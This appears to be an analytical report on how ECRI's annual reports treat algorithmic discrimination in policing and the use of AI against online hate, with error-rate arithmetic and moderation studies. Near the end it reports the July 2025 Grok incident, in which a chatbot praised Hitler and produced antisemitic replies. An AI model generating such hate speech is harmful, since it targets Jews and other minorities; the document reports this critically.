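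Someone outside the police has to examine such records, and ECRI looks mainly to equality bodies for this kind of work. In its 2024 report, ECRI praised some of them for taking on difficult new subjects such as the impact of AI. It also reported that many equality bodies lacked staff and money, that several had suffered significant budget cuts or received new tasks without new resources, and that some still could not give legal advice or go to court. Such a body may know that a police force uses biased software but be unable to test it or challenge its use.

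The same difficulty came up at ECRI's annual seminar with equality bodies, held in Strasbourg on 23 and 24 October 2025. The seminar's main subject was equality at a time of democratic backsliding, but one session dealt with algorithmic bias and racial profiling. ECRI mentions no session on AI in its accounts of the five previous seminars, so the 2025 session suggests that interest is growing.

According to ECRI, the speakers at the session came from equality or human rights institutions in Finland and the Netherlands, Equinet (the European network of equality bodies) and the European Network Against Racism, a civil society organisation. They discussed how to prevent discrimination by AI systems that police and immigration authorities use. They said this requires authorities to assess the systems' effects on equality, be open about the systems and bring together people from different disciplines.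 Participants welcomed the EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention, but several said the effect of both would depend on funding, expertise and coordination between national authorities.

Much of this resembles what Zuiderveen Borgesius had proposed more than six years earlier. The main change is that equality bodies now have laws to use. However, in its chapter on the main trends of 2025, ECRI did not include the risks of AI in policing or immigration control, and mentioned AI only as a promising tool against online hate.

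### What a list of country reports leaves out

ECRI would normally publish a finding about a particular system in a country report. It visited Finland and the Netherlands in 2024, and published its latest reports on the United Kingdom in 2024 and on Finland in 2025. The annual reports list such visits and publications by country but do not summarise what ECRI found. ECRI may therefore have criticised an algorithm that the annual reports do not mention.

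A Dutch case shows how much can be lost in this way. In November 2021, ECRI's chair contributed to a round table on racism and racial profiling, organised by a Dutch parliamentary committee that was examining the government's fraud policy. The inquiry arose from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority had used risk-scoring software that took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Citizenship is one of the grounds in ECRI's mandate, and the case is the kind of European example that its passages on AI lacked. ECRI's 2021 report gave the round table one sentence in the activities chapter and did not mention the scandal or the software.

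## How do the reports treat online hate, and when did AI become part of the remedy?

Online hate appears more consistently in the reports than algorithmic discrimination. It is in the main trends of every report from 2018 to 2023, and the main trends chapter of the 2025 report is entirely about hate speech, online and offline. For most of that time, ECRI treated AI and online hate as separate subjects. The 2025 report was the first whose main trends presented AI as a remedy.

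### From "opinion-bubbles" to bots

In its 2018 report, ECRI wrote that hate speech was particularly common on social media, where it was fed by "opinion-bubbles" in which people communicate with others who hold similar views. So-called fake news made the problem worse because it was often meant to give a distorted picture of minorities. ECRI asked for better regulation and for counter-speech, meaning public replies that contradict hateful statements.

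In the 2019 report, ECRI observed that hate speech had increased again during that year's election campaigns and that in many cases it "sets the tone" on social media. It now criticised a "simplistic, confrontational and often non-factual style of debate". This does not fit easily with the earlier explanation of bubbles, since people in a bubble hardly meet the opponents they would need for a confrontation. Each explanation may be right for different platforms, but the remedy depends on which one applies. Counter-speech doesn't reach people in a closed group, and in an open quarrel it may draw more attention to the original post. ECRI cited no research on either explanation.

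During the pandemic, ECRI wrote about conspiracy theories that blamed Covid-19 on Jews, people of Asian origin, Roma or LGBTI people. It did not say how much of this happened online, but its 2020 report said that online hate speech often incited antisemitic and anti-Muslim violence, and that social media companies must share responsibility for preventing this. ECRI also welcomed a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania*, on the duty of states to protect people from homophobic hate speech online. Two men had posted on Facebook a photograph of themselves kissing and received hundreds of hateful comments, which prosecutors refused to investigate.

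In the 2021 report, ECRI noted that the conspiracy theories had persisted, and described violent attacks on LGBTI community leaders and venues as the ultimate result of hate speech, especially online. The 2022 report mentioned online hate only in passing, but one remark shows how a duty to remove hate speech can harm the groups it should protect. In some countries, ECRI wrote, the authorities had accused civil society organisations of not moderating social media discussions enough, and had used this to restrict or even end their work.

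After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, several countries recorded far more antisemitic incidents in three months than they usually did in a year. Anti-Muslim incidents, including online hate speech, also increased "manyfold" in some countries, according to ECRI's 2023 report. ECRI attributed the increase to the conflict and to people who blamed whole communities for it, and did not discuss the technology that spread the hatred. The 2024 report, published in May 2025, did not include hate speech among its four themes.

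ECRI's political explanation for online hate hardly changes over these years. It repeatedly describes politicians who use hostility towards minorities to win votes, and crises that give them new issues to exploit. It also keeps referring governments to its General Policy Recommendation No. 15 on hate speech, adopted in 2015. Its technical explanation does change. ECRI was concerned with who talks to whom in 2018, with how they talk in 2019, and with fake and anonymous accounts in the 2025 report.

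### The 2025 report

ECRI uses the term hate speech broadly, to cover incitement to hatred as well as insults and negative stereotyping based on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion. Much of it is not a crime, so moderators and computer programs cannot simply apply the criminal code.

ECRI's 2025 report describes action against hateful online content as a major challenge for member states. Such content spreads very quickly and widely through social media and messaging services. Anonymous profiles and bots (accounts run by software) speed up the spread and make it harder to identify who is responsible and impose a penalty that deters others. If one person runs 500 bots from abroad, for example, the police may see 500 apparent authors and be unable to reach the real one.

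ECRI names three further difficulties: the enormous number of posts that platforms and authorities have to deal with, the need to combine state regulation with self-regulation by companies without violating freedom of expression, and the need for authorities, technology companies and civil society to work together effectively. ECRI has seen good practice in cooperation with platforms to improve reporting, and considers it essential that people can report hate speech to both the authorities and the platform, under clear rules for handling the reports.

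It mentions trusted flaggers as part of such a system. These are organisations with recognised expertise whose reports platforms handle first. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, national regulators grant this legal status to competent organisations that are independent of the platforms. The act does not apply in Council of Europe states outside the EU, such as Serbia or Türkiye, which would need to adopt similar rules to create such a status.

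ECRI discusses AI only after this, in a single paragraph. It had observed promising practices in the use of AI and other digital tools to detect, report and moderate online hate speech. It said these tools could make the handling of hateful content more effective, provided there was rigorous human oversight, transparency and appropriate safeguards. The paragraph names no tool, country or result, although ECRI had promised in its 2019 Roadmap to recommend ways of using new technologies against racism.

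ECRI also wrote that such tools are still relatively little used. It may have meant use by police forces, ministries and civil society groups, which can search for hate speech and document it with software, since large platforms have used automated detection for years. *Expert workshop on hate speech* (2021), a concept note from the media freedom office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), already described companies as adopting such tools because of the amount of content. Who uses the tools matters because a platform's software can delete a post, whereas a ministry's may only bring it to an official's attention.

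The publicity gave AI more prominence than the chapter did. The Council of Europe's press release, *Alarming levels of hate speech*, lists "harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) to combat online hate" as one of five key lines of action. It also quotes Bertil Cottier, ECRI's chair, as saying that AI "holds real promise" but must come with human oversight and clear reporting channels. The Council of Europe's *Hack the Hate 2026* (2026), an account of how ECRI members presented the report in Strasbourg that June, does not mention AI. The members spoke about law, reporting systems, education and counter-speech.

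### How automated detection works and where it goes wrong

The simplest systems compare new posts with a list of known hateful images, videos or words. Classifiers are more flexible and learn from thousands of posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. They score each new post, and the platform sets the scores at which it will delete a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human moderator. Some newer systems use large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post and use the surrounding conversation as context.

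All automated tools for detecting hate speech make two kinds of mistake. They miss hate speech that uses irony, code words or deliberate misspellings, or that is written in a language with few labelled examples. They also flag lawful speech that contains the same words as hate speech, for example when a Roma woman quotes an insult that someone shouted at her on a bus, or when members of a minority use a former insult among themselves in a friendly way. In 2021, the OSCE wrote of the "contextual blindness" of automated tools and the risk of bias against marginalised groups. Language models are better at context, but they too learn from human texts and judgements, including prejudiced ones.

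As with facial recognition, even a low error rate produces many false alerts. Suppose users write a million posts, of which 10,000 are hateful. Software that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 8,000 hateful posts and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alerts are wrong. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take a moderator about 460 hours. The average error rate can also hide differences between groups. If Roma users wrote 20,000 of the harmless posts and the software wrongly flagged 6% of those, they could lose 1,200 posts, rather than 400 at the average rate of 2%.

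Moderators who review the alerts can clear many of the 19,800 harmless posts. They never see the 2,000 hateful posts that the software missed, so someone else has to report those. This is a good reason to combine AI with reporting channels, as ECRI and Cottier recommend.

### How well does moderation work in practice?

The best recent evidence on this comes from organisations that report hateful posts and check what happens to them. It covers human and automated moderation together, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

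*digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, by the Slovak organisation digiQ and published by the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), distinguishes between reports from expert organisations and those from ordinary users. When expert organisations used special reporting channels, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content. Ordinary users often waited a long time or received no decision at all. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess their reports of illegal content. TikTok took half an hour, but left nearly 80% of the content up. That speed suggests TikTok relied heavily on software, although digiQ's figures do not prove it.

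These results support ECRI's emphasis on trusted flaggers but also show a weakness of relying on them. Expert organisations can report only a small part of online hate, and someone who receives a threat at night will probably use the ordinary reporting button.

The results also vary widely. In another monitoring exercise, INACH found that TikTok and Facebook removed relatively more of the content users reported, while YouTube and Instagram removed significantly less. Most platforms responded faster and gave more feedback than in earlier exercises, but participating organisations often found the reporting systems "complex, opaque, and inconsistent". Israel National News reports that CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, found an average removal rate of 52.53% in 2025, up from 50% the year before. This rate is not directly comparable with digiQ's 85% because CyberWell counted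 antisemitic content and digiQ counted illegal content. Different languages and ways of choosing posts may explain other differences.

A removal rate also shows how much reported hate speech stays online, but not how many lawful posts a platform deletes. A platform could therefore achieve a high rate by deleting far too much. To estimate how many deletions were mistaken, researchers would need people who know the language and the community to check a random sample of deleted posts.

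### Are ECRI's three conditions enough?

Cottier explained the first condition, human oversight, in the Council of Europe's *Interview with Bertil Cottier, Chair of ECRI, on ECRI’s Annual Report*. He said that AI is not "an automatic fix" and that "responsibility and judgement cannot simply be outsourced to machines". The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify how many moderators a platform needs, which languages they must know or which decisions they must check.

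INACH (2026) compared the transparency reports of Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found very few human moderators for smaller languages. Detection software also tends to be weaker in these languages, which makes the shortage of human oversight more serious.

Transparency could help if platforms had to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by the group a post concerns. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to break accuracy down by official EU language but not by group, and Romani is not an official EU language. A platform could report good accuracy in Slovak and still delete many lawful posts by Slovak Roma. ECRI, whose October 2025 seminar had dealt with biased algorithms in policing, could have asked for a breakdown by group. Such a breakdown would require its own safeguards because it involves sensitive data.

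The third condition, appropriate safeguards, could cover almost anything. Useful safeguards would be a notice explaining why a post was deleted, an appeal to a human being, and testing the software on posts by minorities before a platform uses it. EU law already provides for the first two. ECRI's conditions are sensible, but they are too general for anyone to judge whether a particular tool meets them.

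### Recommendation algorithms and AI-generated hate

All three uses of AI that ECRI describes concern posts that already exist. In the main trends of the 2025 report, ECRI does not discuss the systems that determine how many people see a post or the systems that can generate one.

A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show each user, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. If a hateful post provokes many angry replies, the algorithm may treat them as a sign of interest and show the post to more people, even if nobody at the company intends this. Deleting the post later may achieve little, because after Facebook's median removal time of 41 days, most people who were going to see it probably have.

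Cottier (2026) did raise this problem on the day the report appeared, in *Intervention by Bertil Cottier*, his speech to the representatives of the member governments. He listed "algorithmic amplification" alongside anonymous profiles and coordinated bots, and said, "They can form an infrastructure for hatred." This goes further than the report, because platforms design their own recommendation algorithms, whereas outsiders often run the bots. If amplification is part of the problem, deleting posts faster is not enough, and platforms may have to change how they rank posts.

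The evidence on how much ranking contributes is harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post describes a report that found online antisemitism concentrated on platforms that were more open, more viral and more designed for immediate interaction. This is consistent with Cottier's concern. But open platforms are also easier to search than private messaging groups, so researchers may find more hatred there even if there is just as much elsewhere. The report also concluded that the conflict in the Middle East had intensified existing trends rather than created online antisemitism, so politics and technology may reinforce each other.

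Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, is another source of online hate. At its conference in Sofia in September 2025, INACH named AI-generated hate content among the new challenges. One of the best-known cases occurred that July, when Grok, the chatbot that the US company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies to users. xAI deleted posts, apologised and said a change to its code had made Grok reflect extremist posts by X users. The hate speech came from xAI's own product, so there was no anonymous author to trace, and better reporting by users would have been at most a partial remedy.

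ECRI relies on country visits, which may explain why it left out recommendation algorithms and AI-generated hate. On a visit, its delegation can ask police officers how they trace anonymous accounts, or ask a civil society group how platforms respond to its reports. But neither the police nor the group can normally see how a platform ranks posts. ECRI could also use surveys and research by others on both subjects, as it did for racial profiling.
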